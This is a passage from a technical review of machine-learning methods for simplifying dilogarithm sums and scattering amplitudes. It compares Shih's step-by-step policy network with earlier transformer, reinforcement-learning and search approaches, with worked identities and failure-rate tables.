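The soft loss is lowest when the network splits its probability evenly among the good moves, but a solver doesn't need an even split. The network in the bottom row gives the good moves slightly more probability in total, and its most probable move is a good one, yet its loss is more than twice as high. A loss based on the total, −log Σᵢ π(aᵢ|s), would be about the same for the two networks, at 0.16 and 0.14.

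An even split can also change which move has the highest probability. Suppose 60% of the scrambles leading to some expression can be undone in six equivalent ways, and the other 40% in only one. Each of the six moves gets a probability of 10%, while the single move gets 40%. The greedy rollout therefore picks the single move, which is also a recorded way back, so the choice isn't necessarily a mistake, but it follows the less common route.

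### Why did the soft loss help so much?

Shih reports that switching from the ordinary loss to the soft loss raised the four-point solve rate from 73% to 98%. ("Four-point" means that the process has four particles.) A gain this large is surprising, because the two losses can be the same on average. If the program picks one of the k equivalent actions at random and records it as the only right answer, each has a probability of 1/k of being picked. The expected ordinary loss is then

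(1/k)(−log π(a₁|s)) + … + (1/k)(−log π(aₖ|s))

which is exactly the soft loss. The last column of the table is the average of the two columns before it for the same reason. Random picks would make training noisier, but over hundreds of thousands of examples they should push the parameters in the same direction.

So the gain probably depends on how the program picked its single answer. If it searched the actions in a fixed order and recorded the first match, the network would have had to learn the search order as well as the algebra, and part of that order could be impossible to learn from a summary without slot numbers. If the program picked at random but only once, each expression would have appeared 200 times with the same arbitrary answer, and the network might have started to memorize the picks. That seems less likely to matter much, because the network is small and there are many examples.

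Training with the ordinary loss, but picking a new answer at random on every pass, would help show whether fixed answers caused the lower solve rate. If the rate came out near 98%, fixed answers were the problem. If it stayed near 73%, the cause would have to be the noise or some other difference between the two training runs.

The gain looks even stranger for dilogarithms. Ties like the one in the worked scramble are common there because every starting expression contains a cancelling pair, although Shih rules them out on the grounds that each choice of term and identity gives a unique result. If the scrambler reflects the first term of Li2(x) − Li2(x), the pair becomes −Li2(1 − x) − Li2(x), and reflecting either term now gives zero. Inversion and duplication also leave two ways to undo the step that first breaks up a cancelling pair.

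The dilogarithm network was also trained on single answers, yet it solves nearly every test. Ties between two moves do little harm in a greedy rollout, since an even split still puts both well ahead of the alternatives. Shih also returned to the ordinary loss for loop integrals, and the network ranked the recorded action first on 90.8% of held-out examples. Single answers therefore work in at least two of the three applications, so the problem with them at four points must have a more specific cause than the existence of ties.

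### Keeping the rollout out of trouble

Once trained, the network runs in a greedy rollout, meaning it takes its top-ranked action at every step. In the seminar slides, Shih describes this as sufficient for the scrambled test expressions of both kinds. The method still adds some support to the rollout, because greedy choices can fail in ways that more training may not fix.

The simplest failure is an endless loop. The network has no memory, so it ranks the actions in the same order each time it reaches the same expression. If it reflects Li2(x) to get −Li2(1 − x) and then reflects that term, it is back where it started and will repeat the two moves until the program stops it. Shih's program therefore records every action taken on each expression and masks those actions if the expression comes up again. The network can still return to Li2(x), but on its second visit it has to take its second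 choice. This masking is the only aid the network gets when it simplifies dilogarithms.

For amplitudes, the program can also backtrack. After a bad choice of action, a rollout may produce longer and longer expressions without repeating one, so the ban on repeats never applies. The program saves expressions that have fewer brackets than those just before and after them in the rollout. If the rollout runs out of steps or time, the program returns to the best saved expression and tries the next-ranked action there. It can do this up to ten times, but fewer than 2% of the test expressions required any backtracking.

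The time limits make the results depend on the computer, because a faster machine may solve an expression that a slower one can't finish in time. Shih's paper gives 30 seconds per step and two to three minutes per expression, while Fei and Liu describe the 30 seconds as a limit on each backtracking attempt. The effect of computer speed seems small. In Fei and Liu's rerun, the number of unsolved expressions differed from Shih's by no more than two for each number of particles, even though they measured simplicity a little differently.

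The last aid limits how fast expressions grow. Every amplitude identity can replace one bracket with a sum, and a large expression takes longer to rewrite and may not fit in the network's slots. So Shih's program masks any action that would add more than a set number of terms. A limit of one extra term worked best, and it helped most with six particles.

Momentum conservation may explain this. In its usual form, it replaces a bracket with one product for four particles, two for five and three for six. Applied to a single term with no cancellations, it adds zero, one or two terms respectively, so only the six-particle version exceeds the limit.

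To apply the limit correctly, the program has to count terms after merging and cancelling, because an identity with many products can still shorten the expression. In a six-particle example from Fei and Liu, one move replaced a bracket with a sum of nine products, yet the expression shrank from 12 terms to six. The limit lets an expression grow by one term at a time, but rules out any solution that needs a step adding two or more.

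### What counts as solved

Shih scores the results in two ways. *Source-relative success* means the output is simpler than the input. *Target-relative success* means the output is at least as simple as the target, the expression that was scrambled to make the test case. If a scramble turned two dilogarithms into nine and the network reduces them to four, the result counts as a source-relative success but not a target-relative one.

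Dilogarithm sums are scored by their number of terms alone. Amplitudes are scored by both terms and brackets, and a bracket raised to the power n counts as n brackets. Source-relative success requires at least one of the two counts to fall and the other not to rise, so going from six terms and 30 brackets to four terms and 32 brackets doesn't qualify. Target-relative success requires both counts to be no higher than the target's.

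Even the stricter standard doesn't require the simplest possible form, because a target is only the expression that a program started from. Fei and Liu let their search continue without a target on 296 of the five-particle test cases with nonzero targets. In 32 of them, it found an expression with fewer numerator brackets than the target.

The program also uses the target while it runs. In the dilogarithm tests, a rollout succeeds as soon as the number of terms reaches the target's, even if later moves would have made the sum longer again. With a new expression and no target, the program would have to run to its step limit and return the simplest expression it had found. That could well be the expression it would have stopped at with a target, but the run would take longer and nothing would show that the simplification was finished. Backtracking would also need a new rule, because in the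 tests it starts only after a rollout fails to reach the target.

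## Results on sums of dilogarithms

The dilogarithm problem comes from Dersy and colleagues. The task is to reduce a sum of dilogarithms to the simplest form reachable using the reflection, inversion and duplication identities. Each dilogarithm's argument is a ratio of two polynomials in x. Before scrambling, the polynomials have degree at most two and integer coefficients from −2 to 2, which allows about 7,000 different arguments.

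### Search and reinforcement learning

They began with sums that all reduce to zero, so the goal is always the same. A program built each sum from one to four cancelling pairs and scrambled it with up to seven moves. They kept 1,500 of these sums for testing.

Their conventional benchmark, the modified best-first search, solved 91% of the test within ten steps. The three-term sum from the background section shows how it works:

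2Li2(x) − 2Li2(1 + x) + Li2(1 − x²)

None of the nine moves shortens this, so the search falls back on its rule for ties and reflects the first term. The same thing happens at the next two steps, and by then it has reflected all three terms:

−2Li2(1 − x) + 2Li2(−x) − Li2(x²)

Now applying the duplication identity to 2Li2(−x) cancels the last term and leaves −2Li2(1 − x) − 2Li2(x). One more reflection reduces this to zero. The solution has five steps, but the search tried 42 moves to find it. Over the whole test, it averaged 39 moves per solved sum.

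The search never accepts a longer sum, because reflecting a term either shortens the sum or leaves its length unchanged. It therefore can't simplify sums that must grow before they can shrink, which may account for some of the 9% it missed.

The reinforcement-learning agent could act only on the first term of a sum. Its four actions were the three identities and a rotation that brought the next term to the front. Dersy and colleagues trained four versions on 13,500 sums. In greedy rollouts, these solved 50% to 59% of the test sums, compared with 13% for random moves. A beam search that kept three candidates raised the range to 78–89%. The version that reached 89% solved only 53% in greedy rollouts, so the right move was often its second choice. It tried about 20 moves per solved sum, half as many as the conventional search, but solved slightly fewer sums.

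### The symbol and the two transformers

Dersy and colleagues also trained transformers, and for these they needed the symbol. It turns a dilogarithm or a product of two logarithms into ordered pairs, written with the sign ⊗:

- Li2(x) becomes −(1 − x) ⊗ x
- ln(x) ln(y) becomes x ⊗ y + y ⊗ x

Products split as they do in a logarithm, so ab ⊗ c = a ⊗ c + b ⊗ c, and likewise on the right. Constant factors, including minus signs, drop out. These rules are enough to prove duplication:

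Li2(x²) → −(1 − x²) ⊗ x² = −2(1 − x) ⊗ x − 2(1 + x) ⊗ x

The right-hand side is the symbol of 2Li2(x) + 2Li2(−x), as the identity requires.

The order within a pair matters, but a product of logarithms contributes the same pair in both orders. Swapping the order of every pair and subtracting the result from the original therefore removes these products. If two expressions agree after this subtraction, their dilogarithms are equivalent.

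The first transformer took the scrambled sum itself as input, not its symbol, and output a short sum directly. It was trained on 2.5 million pairs of long and short sums. Its task was harder than the agent's, with up to three terms in the answer and up to ten scrambling moves. The symbol was used only to check the answers. Only 53% matched the stored target exactly, but the check showed that 91% were correct. The two figures differ because reflection and inversion give each dilogarithm six equally short forms. With one standard form for every target, the rate was 92%.

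The second transformer did the translation task mentioned in the background section, turning symbols back into functions. Unlike the first, it could also produce products of logarithms.

| Method | Test | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | Sums that reduce to zero | 13% |
| Reinforcement learning, greedy | Same | 50–59% |
| Reinforcement learning, beam search | Same | 78–89% |
| Modified best-first search | Same | 91% |
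| Transformer, sum to sum | Targets of zero to three terms | 91%, or 92% with standard forms |
| Transformer, symbol to function | Symbols of dilogarithms and logarithms | 82%, or 91% with five guesses |

A rule-based program solved 59% of the symbol test. The symbol transformer did almost as well on the next two functions in the dilogarithm's family, Li3 and Li4, for which Dersy and colleagues had no rule-based program to compare it with.

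Shih compares the policy network with the sum-to-sum transformer, since the two do the same job.

### Training data and test set

Shih split the 100,000 training scrambles equally among targets of zero, one, two and three terms. Each scramble used at most five moves for targets of zero or one term, six for two terms, and seven for three.

Shih tested the method on the 5,000 sums that Dersy and colleagues had used to test the sum-to-sum transformer, after removing two groups. The first was 164 sums that also appeared in the training data, either as a finished scramble or as an intermediate step. The second was 128 sums that had no more terms than their targets, so there was nothing to shorten. Since 29 sums were in both groups, 4,737 remained.

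Removing the second group can't have made Shih's model look better, because those sums meet the target-relative standard before the first move. The overlap check caught only exact repeats, including those with the terms in a different order, so a test sum that differed from a training example by one reflection would have stayed in the test set.

### Six failures against 399

By the target-relative standard, Shih's model failed on six of the 4,737 sums, or 0.13%. Shih reran the 2022 transformer on the same sums, and it failed on 399, or 8.4%.

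| | Test sums | Shih's model: failures | 2022 transformer: failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Terms in target** | | | |
| 0 | 810 | 1 | 1 (0.1%) |
| 1 | 902 | 2 | 41 (4.5%) |
| 2 | 1,160 | 2 | 104 (9.0%) |
| 3 | 1,865 | 1 | 253 (13.6%) |
| **Scrambling moves** | | | |
| 1–5 | 2,043 | 0 | 104 (5.1%) |
| 6 | 546 | 1 | 37 (6.8%) |
| 7 | 554 | 2 | 60 (10.8%) |
| 8 | 562 | 0 | 50 (8.9%) |
| 9 | 577 | 2 | 82 (14.2%) |
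| 10 | 455 | 1 | 66 (14.5%) |

The two models tie on sums that reduce to zero, but the transformer only has to output "0", while the policy network has to find every step of the reduction. These 810 sums also provide the closest available comparison with the reinforcement-learning agent, which solved at most 59% of its own zero-target test in greedy rollouts.

Shih's model solved 398 of the transformer's 399 failures, and the transformer solved five of Shih's six, so only one sum defeated both.

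Shih's model failed on three of 1,594 sums scrambled with eight to ten moves, more than any training example had. It also failed on three of 1,100 sums scrambled with six or seven moves, so there is no sign that it does worse as the number of moves grows. For most targets, the training examples had at most five or six moves. The 2022 transformer was trained on scrambles of up to ten moves, but its failure rate almost tripled between the sums with the fewest moves and those with the most. Shih's explanation is that his policy network learns single steps, which it can combine into solutions of any length.

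Sequence-to-sequence models can also work beyond their training range. Fan, Jejjala and Lei (2026), in *Machine learning modularity*, trained one to simplify products of elliptic Gamma functions, which appear in supersymmetric field theories. It was right 97.2% of the time on scrambles of three to six moves per function, the range it trained on, and 93.0% on scrambles of seven to ten. The problem is different, so these rates are weak evidence about dilogarithms, but accuracy did fall steadily as the scrambles got deeper.

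Shih's solutions were also shorter than the scrambles on average. The ratio of solution steps to scrambling moves fell from 0.90 for two-move scrambles to 0.80 for ten-move ones, so undoing ten moves took about eight steps. Shih attributes this to redundant moves in the scrambles, which the network learns to bypass. The scoring probably contributes too, because only the number of terms counts. If the scrambler reflects a target of 5Li2(x), the result is −5Li2(1 − x), which is still one term, so the network never has to undo that move.

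The comparison favours Shih's model in two ways. Its rollouts end as soon as the sum is as short as the target, while the transformer has to predict how long its answer should be. The transformer also got only one guess per sum. On the symbol task, allowing five guesses halved the failure rate, and the symbol check could have picked out a correct guess here too. Even if five guesses had halved the transformer's 399 failures, it would still have had more than 30 times as many as Shih's model.

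More importantly, neither paper reports a result for conventional search on this harder test. The modified best-first search had beaten reinforcement learning on the easier test, and Fei and Liu later solved all the public amplitude test cases with a less restricted search and no training.

### Wrong answers and unfinished ones

The two models fail in different ways. Whenever the 2022 transformer missed the target, its answer was not equal to the input, so it never gave a correct expression that was just too long.

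Its wrong answers can look convincing. In the original test, 97% of its answers had the same number of terms as the target. Dersy and colleagues list its five best guesses for a sum that reduces to 4Li2(−x² + 2x − 1). Four are correct, including −4Li2(−1/(x² − 2x + 1)). The fifth, −4Li2(−1/(x² + 2x + 1)), is wrong, although it differs from that correct answer by only one sign.

Shih's six failures are all equal to the input, and four of them are shorter than it. In one, nine scrambling moves had turned zero into a sum of five terms. The network got it down to two:

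−3Li2((2x² − x − 2)/(x² + x − 2)) − 3Li2((−x² + 2x)/(x² + x − 2))

The two arguments add up to 1, so reflecting either term gives zero. Simply trying all six available moves would have finished the job.

In another failure, the network reduced 11 terms to five when the target had three. The two surplus terms were −7Li2(−1/x) and −7Li2(1/(x + 1)). Reflecting the first, inverting it and reflecting it again turns it into 7Li2(1/(x + 1)), which cancels the second. The first two moves make no visible progress.

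The network made no headway at all with the other two sums. One of them has only three terms, but its arguments contain polynomials of degree eight. It becomes readable with the abbreviation t = (1 − 2x − 2x²)/(x² + 2):

−4Li2(t²/(1 − t²)) − 2Li2((1 − t²)²/t⁴) + 8Li2(1/(1 + t))

1. Invert the first term. It becomes 4Li2((1 − t²)/t²).
2. Duplicate the result. This gives −4Li2((t² − 1)/t²) + 2Li2((1 − t²)²/t⁴), and the second part cancels the middle term of the sum.

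Two moves are therefore enough to remove a term, and five more lead to the target, −8Li2(t).

The network has no such abbreviation. It receives the coefficients of the written-out polynomials, with room for only six per polynomial. A polynomial of degree eight can have nine, so the program cuts some off. The other sum that the network failed to shorten also contains polynomials of degree eight, and its rollout went from four terms to eight in 50 steps. The missing coefficients may partly explain these failures, although the network solves nearly all the other sums that repeated duplication has made complicated.

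Scramble depth may matter too. Five of the six failures had more scrambling moves than any training example with the same number of target terms.

### A real integral that needs another identity

The test sums have one variable and need only three identities, and both papers leave out logarithms and constants. A physics calculation may fall outside any of these limits. Dersy and colleagues open their paper with a Compton-scattering integral that has only one variable but can't be simplified with the three identities.

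Without the logarithms and constants, direct integration gives

Li2(1 − rz₁) + Li2(1 − rz₂)

where r depends on the collision energy, and z₁ and z₂ are the complex numbers (1 + i√3)/2 and (1 − i√3)/2. The simplified form is

Li2(−r) − ⅓Li2(−r³)

Reflecting both terms of the first expression gives −Li2(rz₁) − Li2(rz₂). The next step needs the threefold identity, which relates the dilogarithm of a number to the dilogarithms of its three cube roots. The cube roots of −r³ are −r, rz₁ and rz₂, so

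Li2(−r³) = 3Li2(−r) + 3Li2(rz₁) + 3Li2(rz₂)

Rearranging this turns the reflected sum into the simplified form. Duplication is the twofold case of the same family of identities, because x and −x are the two square roots of x².

No combination of reflection, inversion and duplication can replace the threefold identity here. Reflection and inversion leave the degree of an argument unchanged, while duplication produces one argument of the same degree and one of twice the degree. Starting from rz₁ and rz₂, which have degree one in r, the moves can reach only degrees that are powers of two, so they cannot produce −r³, which has degree three.

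Adding the threefold identity as a fourth move would increase the number of actions only from 45 to 60. But the move would introduce complex numbers into the arguments, and Shih's network accepts only polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The score would not improve either, because the integral has two dilogarithms in r both before and after, though the physicist gains a formula without complex numbers.

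The symbol avoids these difficulties. For the full integral it is

((r² − r + 1)/r) ⊗ r

The complex numbers have gone, because (r − z₁)(r − z₂) = r² − r + 1. This polynomial also equals (r³ + 1)/(r + 1), so the product rule gives

⅓(1 + r³) ⊗ r³ − (1 + r) ⊗ r − r ⊗ r

These three pieces are the symbols of −⅓Li2(−r³), Li2(−r) and −½ln²(r). Together they give the simplified integral except for its constant, π²/18. The difficult part is noticing that r³ + 1 is useful.

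A cubed argument also appears outside this integral. The full Compton calculation uses 12 functions of this type, and the rule-based program handled 11 of them directly. The twelfth needed a change of variable, and its answer contains Li2(−z³), where z is the new variable.

The network ignores the logarithms when it chooses its steps. Each reflection or inversion adds a product of logarithms to the full expression, so a solution that ends with one dilogarithm may also contain several of these products. The product rule for logarithms can usually simplify them afterwards.

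### The five-term identity

One relation with two free variables covers reflection, inversion, duplication and much more. With logarithms and constants left out, it says that

Li2(x) + Li2(y) + Li2((1 − x)/(1 − xy)) + Li2(1 − xy) + Li2((1 − y)/(1 − xy))

is zero. In full, the sum equals

π²/2 − ln(x) ln(1 − x) − ln(y) ln(1 − y) − ln((1 − x)/(1 − xy)) ln((1 − y)/(1 − xy))

At x = y = ½, both sides equal about 3.8095. Kirillov's *Dilogarithm identities* (1995) credits the identity to William Spence (1809) and Niels Abel (1830).

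Choosing y produces simpler identities. Setting y = 0 gives reflection. Setting y = x gives

2Li2(x) + 2Li2(1/(1 + x)) + Li2(1 − x²)

which becomes the background section's three-term sum when the middle term is inverted. Reflection and inversion then turn it into duplication.

The symbol gives a short proof, based on a pattern that *Pentagramma Mirificum and elliptic functions* (2011) sets out. If the five arguments are placed in a ring in the order x, 1 − xy, y, (1 − y)/(1 − xy), (1 − x)/(1 − xy), then for every argument b, 1 − b is the product of b's two neighbours. For example, the neighbours of x multiply to 1 − x. The symbol of Li2(b), which is −(1 − b) ⊗ b, therefore splits into two terms, each pairing a neighbour with b. Around the whole ring, every pair of neighbours appears once in each order. The symbol of a product of two logarithms has the same pattern, so no dilogarithms remain.

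Mathematicians have long believed that every dilogarithm identity follows from the five-term identity. *Clean Single-Valued Polylogarithms* (2021) calls this claim a kind of "folklore" that authors often repeat without explicit proof, and Fan and colleagues describe it as a conjecture. Dersy and colleagues expect it to hold at least for identities in one variable, the kind in Shih's tests. If so, the threefold identity also follows from the five-term identity, and a long enough series of five-term steps could in principle simplify the Compton integral.

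The five-term identity would be much harder to use as a move in Shih's method than the other three. It replaces one dilogarithm with four, and y can be any rational function of x, so even a single term allows infinitely many moves. The network could not score them all from a fixed list, and the program could no longer label training examples by trying every move.

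## Results on short scattering amplitudes

Amplitudes have more identities than dilogarithm sums do, and each identity comes in several versions. But unlike the five-term identity, these identities allow only a finite number of moves on any expression, so a program can still label training examples by trying every move.

### Spinor brackets and their identities

The energy and momentum of a massless particle, such as a gluon, fit into a 2 × 2 matrix whose determinant is zero. Any such matrix is a column of two numbers multiplied by a row of two numbers. These two pairs are the particle's spinors. If particles i and j have first spinors (aᵢ, bᵢ) and (aⱼ, bⱼ), their angle bracket is

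⟨ij⟩ = aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ

The square bracket [ij] comes from the second spinors in the same way. Swapping the two particles in a bracket changes its sign, so ⟨21⟩ = −⟨12⟩, and the bracket of a particle with itself is zero.

The *Schouten identity* holds because spinors have only two components, so that any three of them are linearly dependent. For particles 1 to 4 it says that

⟨12⟩⟨34⟩ + ⟨14⟩⟨23⟩ = ⟨13⟩⟨24⟩

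Suppose the first four spinors are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 2). Then ⟨12⟩ = 1, ⟨13⟩ = 1, ⟨14⟩ = 2, ⟨23⟩ = −1, ⟨24⟩ = −1 and ⟨34⟩ = 1. The left side of the identity is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, and the right side is 1 × (−1) = −1. Replacing the left side with the right turns two terms into one, and the reverse replacement is a scrambling move.

*Momentum conservation* mixes the two kinds of bracket. If all particles count as incoming, their momenta add up to zero, and for any choice of i and k

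Σⱼ ⟨ij⟩[jk] = 0

The second spinors (−1, −1), (−1, −2), (1, 0) and (0, 1) satisfy this condition together with the first spinors above. They give [12] = 1, [13] = 1, [14] = −1, [23] = 2, [24] = −1 and [34] = 1. For i = 1 and k = 3, only two products are nonzero, and their sum is ⟨12⟩[23] + ⟨14⟩[43] = 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0.

The third family, *momentum squared*, comes from splitting the particles into two groups. The groups have equal and opposite total momenta, so the squares of those momenta are equal. Putting particles 1 and 4 in one group and 2 and 3 in the other gives ⟨14⟩[14] = ⟨23⟩[23], and both sides are −2 in the example.

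This last family is redundant. *Learning the Simplicity of Scattering Amplitudes* (Cheung, Dersy and Schwartz, 2024), the earlier work that Shih set out to improve on, derives the same equation by using momentum conservation twice. The paper keeps the third family because it can replace several steps with one.

They also explain why a change of variables doesn't remove the problem. Writing every first spinor as (1, z) turns each angle bracket into a difference of two z's, which makes the Schouten identity automatic, but momentum conservation still allows many forms of the same expression. Momentum twistors, another set of variables, build in momentum conservation, but they have four components and so obey a higher-dimensional version of the Schouten identity.

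### Two moves on a typical expression

Cheung and colleagues list a four-particle training example of median complexity:

⟨34⟩[13]²[34]³ / (⟨23⟩[14]) + 2⟨34⟩[13]²[23][34]² / (⟨23⟩[12]) + ⟨34⟩[13]²[14][23]²[34] / (⟨23⟩[12]²)

Over the common denominator ⟨23⟩[12]²[14], the numerator is

⟨34⟩[34][13]² × ([12]²[34]² + 2[12][34][14][23] + [14]²[23]²)

Two moves simplify it:

1. Use the Schouten identity to replace [12] with ([13][24] − [14][23]) / [34] throughout the numerator. The three terms in parentheses collapse to [13]²[24]².
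2. Use momentum squared to replace ⟨34⟩ with ⟨12⟩[12] / [34]. This removes [34] and cancels one power of [12] in the denominator.

The result is a single term:

⟨12⟩[13]⁴[24]² / (⟨23⟩[12][14])

With the numbers above, the original terms are 1, −4 and 4, and the short form is 1. The first move has to rewrite [12] in both terms that contain it, because rewriting it in only one would leave a sum of several terms.

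### The earlier one-shot model

Cheung and colleagues considered training a model to choose moves like these, but expected such methods to struggle with longer expressions and more identities. They instead treated the task as translation, using a sequence-to-sequence model with one symbol for each bracket.

To make the training data, a program first generated a random target, either zero or a sum of one to three terms over a common denominator, with coefficients of 1 or −1. It gave all the terms the same physical dimensions and the same dependence on each particle's spin, because terms that differ in either can't belong to the same amplitude. It then scrambled the target with one, two or three moves, using each number equally often.

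Some of those moves put in new material before rewriting it. The program could multiply by a fraction such as ⟨12⟩/⟨12⟩ and rewrite the numerator, or add [34] − [34] and rewrite one of the two brackets. The second trick can produce three terms with the factor

[14][35] − [13][45] − [15][34]

which is zero by the Schouten identity, although nothing visibly cancels. A target of zero has no brackets to rewrite, so its scramble has to begin this way.

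Cheung and colleagues trained separate models for four, five and six particles, each on 10 million pairs of long and short expressions. Training took between 45 and 80 hours on one GPU. They also released test sets of about 10,000 expressions for each number of particles. *SciPost Physics* published the work in February 2025, after the team corrected a small error in the six-particle training data and retrained that model.

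To catch wrong answers, the program evaluates the input and output expressions at two sets of momenta and compares the values to nine digits. This check lets it generate many guesses and keep the best correct one. With one guess, the models gave a correct and simpler expression for 92.0%, 90.0% and 93.1% of the four-, five- and six-particle tests. With 20 guesses from a beam search, the rates rose to 98.8%, 96.1% and 97.0%.

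The models did much worse on scrambles with more moves than those they had trained on. Using 20 guesses from a mixture of beam search and random sampling, the five-particle model succeeded on 99.9% of one-move scrambles and 93.6% of three-move ones, but only 74.0% at four moves and 46.2% at five. Training on scrambles of up to five moves helped, but accuracy fell well short of 99%, and doubling the training data added little. For longer expressions, Cheung and colleagues therefore built a second network that groups terms likely to simplify together.

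### Shih's list of moves

Shih returned to the step-by-step approach that Cheung and colleagues had passed over. Each action consists of choosing a bracket, a place to rewrite it and a version of an identity to apply. With n particles, a bracket can be rewritten using (n − 2)(n − 3)/2 versions of the Schouten identity, 2(n − 1) versions of momentum conservation and 2ⁿ⁻² versions of the momentum-squared identity. For four particles, the total is 1 + 6 + 4 = 11 versions.

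| Particles | Brackets | Places | Identity versions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 1,452 |
| 5 | 20 | 11 | 19 | 4,180 |
| 6 | 30 | 31 | 32 | 29,760 |

The number of actions increases from five to six particles partly because of the physics and partly because Shih raised the number of slots for individual terms from 10 to 30, since six-particle expressions are longer. With 10 slots, the six-particle network would have had 10,560 actions.

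Each network trained on 500,000 scrambles using the soft loss. Each earlier model used 20 times as many pairs, but each scramble also supplied the steps that undo it.

Cheung and colleagues' generator already had the two extra scrambling moves in Shih's training data, multiplying by one and adding zero. The change from one-shot answers to single steps is therefore a more likely reason for the better results than a richer set of scrambles.

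### Failures on the public test sets

Before testing, Shih removed 128 expressions whose targets were not simpler than the inputs and 37 that also appeared in the training data. All but 14 of these were four-particle expressions, and none were six-particle expressions. Shih then ran his networks and the earlier models on the remaining 30,059 expressions, using a beam search with 20 guesses for the earlier models.

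The table gives failures by the target-relative standard.

| | Test expressions | Shih's model: failures | Earlier model: failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Particles** | | | |
| 4 | 9,869 | 11 (0.11%) | 176 (1.8%) |
| 5 | 10,256 | 36 (0.35%) | 414 (4.0%) |
| 6 | 9,934 | 63 (0.63%) | 304 (3.1%) |
| **Terms in target** | | | |
| 0 | 2,857 | 1 (0.04%) | 6 (0.2%) |
| 1 | 13,617 | 8 (0.06%) | 102 (0.7%) |
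| 2 | 7,764 | 16 (0.2%) | 256 (3.3%) |
| 3 | 5,821 | 85 (1.5%) | 530 (9.1%) |

Shih's model fails less often in every row, but its advantage shrinks as the number of particles grows. The earlier model had 16 times as many failures with four particles, about 12 times as many with five, and about five times as many with six.

Three-term targets make up less than a fifth of the tests but account for more than three quarters of the failures of Shih's model. Shih writes that the gap between the models widens as targets get longer. The difference in their failure rates does grow, from less than one percentage point for one-term targets to almost eight for three-term targets, but the ratio of the rates falls from 16 to 1 for two-term targets to about 6 to 1 for three-term targets.

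Of the 110 outputs from Shih's method that missed the target, 84 were still simpler than the input. The usual problem was too many terms rather than too many brackets. Since every step applies a valid identity, a physicist could use these partly simplified outputs. The earlier model partly simplified only 74 of its 894 failures, 57 of them with four particles. In the other 820 cases, none of its 20 guesses was both correct and simpler than the input.

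### How much backtracking helped

Backtracking, which sends a failed rollout back to an earlier expression, was rarely needed.

| Particles | Tests that needed backtracking | Share of those it rescued |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 84% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 41% |
| 6 | 1.9% | 53% |

The first column is also the failure rate of the greedy rollout on its own. All three rates are lower than the earlier model's, so Shih's networks would have outperformed it without backtracking, even though that model had 20 guesses.

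The rescue rates for five and six particles are only a rough guide, because they don't fit the final results. With four particles, 0.8% of the tests is about 79 expressions, and rescuing 84% of them leaves 13, close to the 11 failures in the table. With five particles, the same calculation leaves about 91 failures, but Shih reports 36. With six, it leaves about 89, and he reports 63. Shih's general description of the method also gives a rescue rate of about 72%, which matches none of the three. These mismatches may arise because he measured backtracking before he adopted the limit on how many terms a move may add.

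### Expressions that defeat both models

Shih calls the two models' failures "nearly disjoint." Of the expressions that the earlier model fails on, his model solves 97.2% with four particles, 98.1% with five and 96.4% with six. That leaves about 5, 8 and 11 expressions, respectively, that neither model solves. Running both models and keeping the better answer would cut the total number of failures from 110 to about 24.

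The failures shared by both models are a small fraction of the earlier model's failures but not of Shih's, which are far fewer. Of the 11 four-particle expressions that Shih's model fails on, the earlier model also fails on five. If the two models failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would be about 0.2 for four particles and fewer than four across all three sets. Some expressions are evidently hard for both methods, and a hybrid would not help with those.

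### How strong is the comparison?

The comparison with the earlier model is fairer than the one for dilogarithms. Both models are tested on the same expressions by the same standard, and the earlier one is allowed 20 guesses, with the wrong ones filtered out. Fei and Liu also reran the earlier models and found success rates of 98.2%, 96.0% and 96.9%, the same as Shih's to one decimal place.

With more guesses, the earlier model would have done better, but probably not as well as Shih's. When Cheung and colleagues allowed it 100 guesses, from a mixture of beam search and random sampling, and counted any correct answer simpler than the input, it failed on 0.4%, 1.3% and 0.9% of the tests. By Shih's version of that looser standard, his model fails on 0.03%, 0.07% and 0.16%. The two papers measure simplicity differently, so these figures are not exactly comparable, but the earlier model's failure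 rate is at least five times Shih's.

The earlier model is faster, at least on the hardware Fei and Liu used. It took about 0.17 seconds per expression on a data-center GPU, while Shih's took an average of 1.6 to 6.6 seconds on one processor core, depending on the number of particles.

Matching the target is a weaker test of simplification with four particles than with five or six, because a random four-particle target is often not the shortest form. With 50 guesses, Cheung and colleagues' four-particle model found a form with fewer distinct brackets than the target for 63% of the test expressions, compared with 7% for five particles and 2.5% for six. Four-particle momentum conservation usually equates one product with another, so the same amplitude has many forms of similar length. A success rate of 99.9% with four particles thus includes many outputs that could be shorter.

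All the test expressions are also fairly short, averaging about four, seven and ten terms for four, five and six particles, and none was scrambled with more than three moves. Cheung and colleagues discarded any expression longer than 1,000 symbols. This hardly affected the four-particle expressions, but it removed 8% of all six-particle expressions and close to 15% of those with three moves, so the test excluded some of the hardest cases.

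Shih tested the dilogarithm networks on deeper scrambles, but not the amplitude networks. Fei and Liu tested the amplitude networks on larger expressions, with 15 to 30 scrambling moves and a limit on the number of numerator brackets. An output only had to match the target's number of numerator brackets to count as correct. With a limit of 60 brackets, Shih's networks solved 98% to 100% of the expressions at every depth. With a limit of 150, they solved 85% to 90% with four particles, 89% to 92% with five, and 95% or 96% with six. Raising the limit from 60 to 250 lowered their success rate by 21 to 42 percentage points, while changing the number of moves changed it by at most 13. Length is therefore a greater obstacle than depth for Shih's networks. Part of the four-particle decline comes from expressions that don't fit the network's input.

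A more serious gap is the lack of an untrained search as a baseline. Such a search should do well on shallow scrambles. If the test sets have the same mix as the training data, about a third of the expressions are one move from their targets, and a program could solve those by trying every move once. A four-particle expression with 220 possible moves has 48,400 sequences of two moves, which a computer can check without any guidance, and about 10.6 million sequences of three. The number of sequences grows quickly for longer expressions, so trying them all would be impractical for the whole test. A best-first search, such as the one Fei and Liu later used to solve the whole test, needs to try far fewer moves.

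## Simplifying five-gluon amplitudes of up to 228 terms

The amplitude tests described so far all used random scrambles. Shih also tested the five-particle network on 1,024 expressions for a single five-gluon amplitude, taken directly from Feynman diagrams. Aurélien Dersy, a member of both earlier teams, provided them. They range from 8 to 228 terms, averaging about 90, and all equal the same one-term formula.

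### One amplitude, 1,024 expressions

The one-term formula is the five-gluon case of the Parke-Taylor formula. The general version, named after Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor, applies to diagrams without closed loops when two gluons, i and j, have negative helicity (their spin points against their motion) and all the others have positive helicity. For n gluons in a fixed cyclic order, the amplitude is

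⟨ij⟩⁴ / (⟨12⟩ ⟨23⟩ … ⟨n1⟩)

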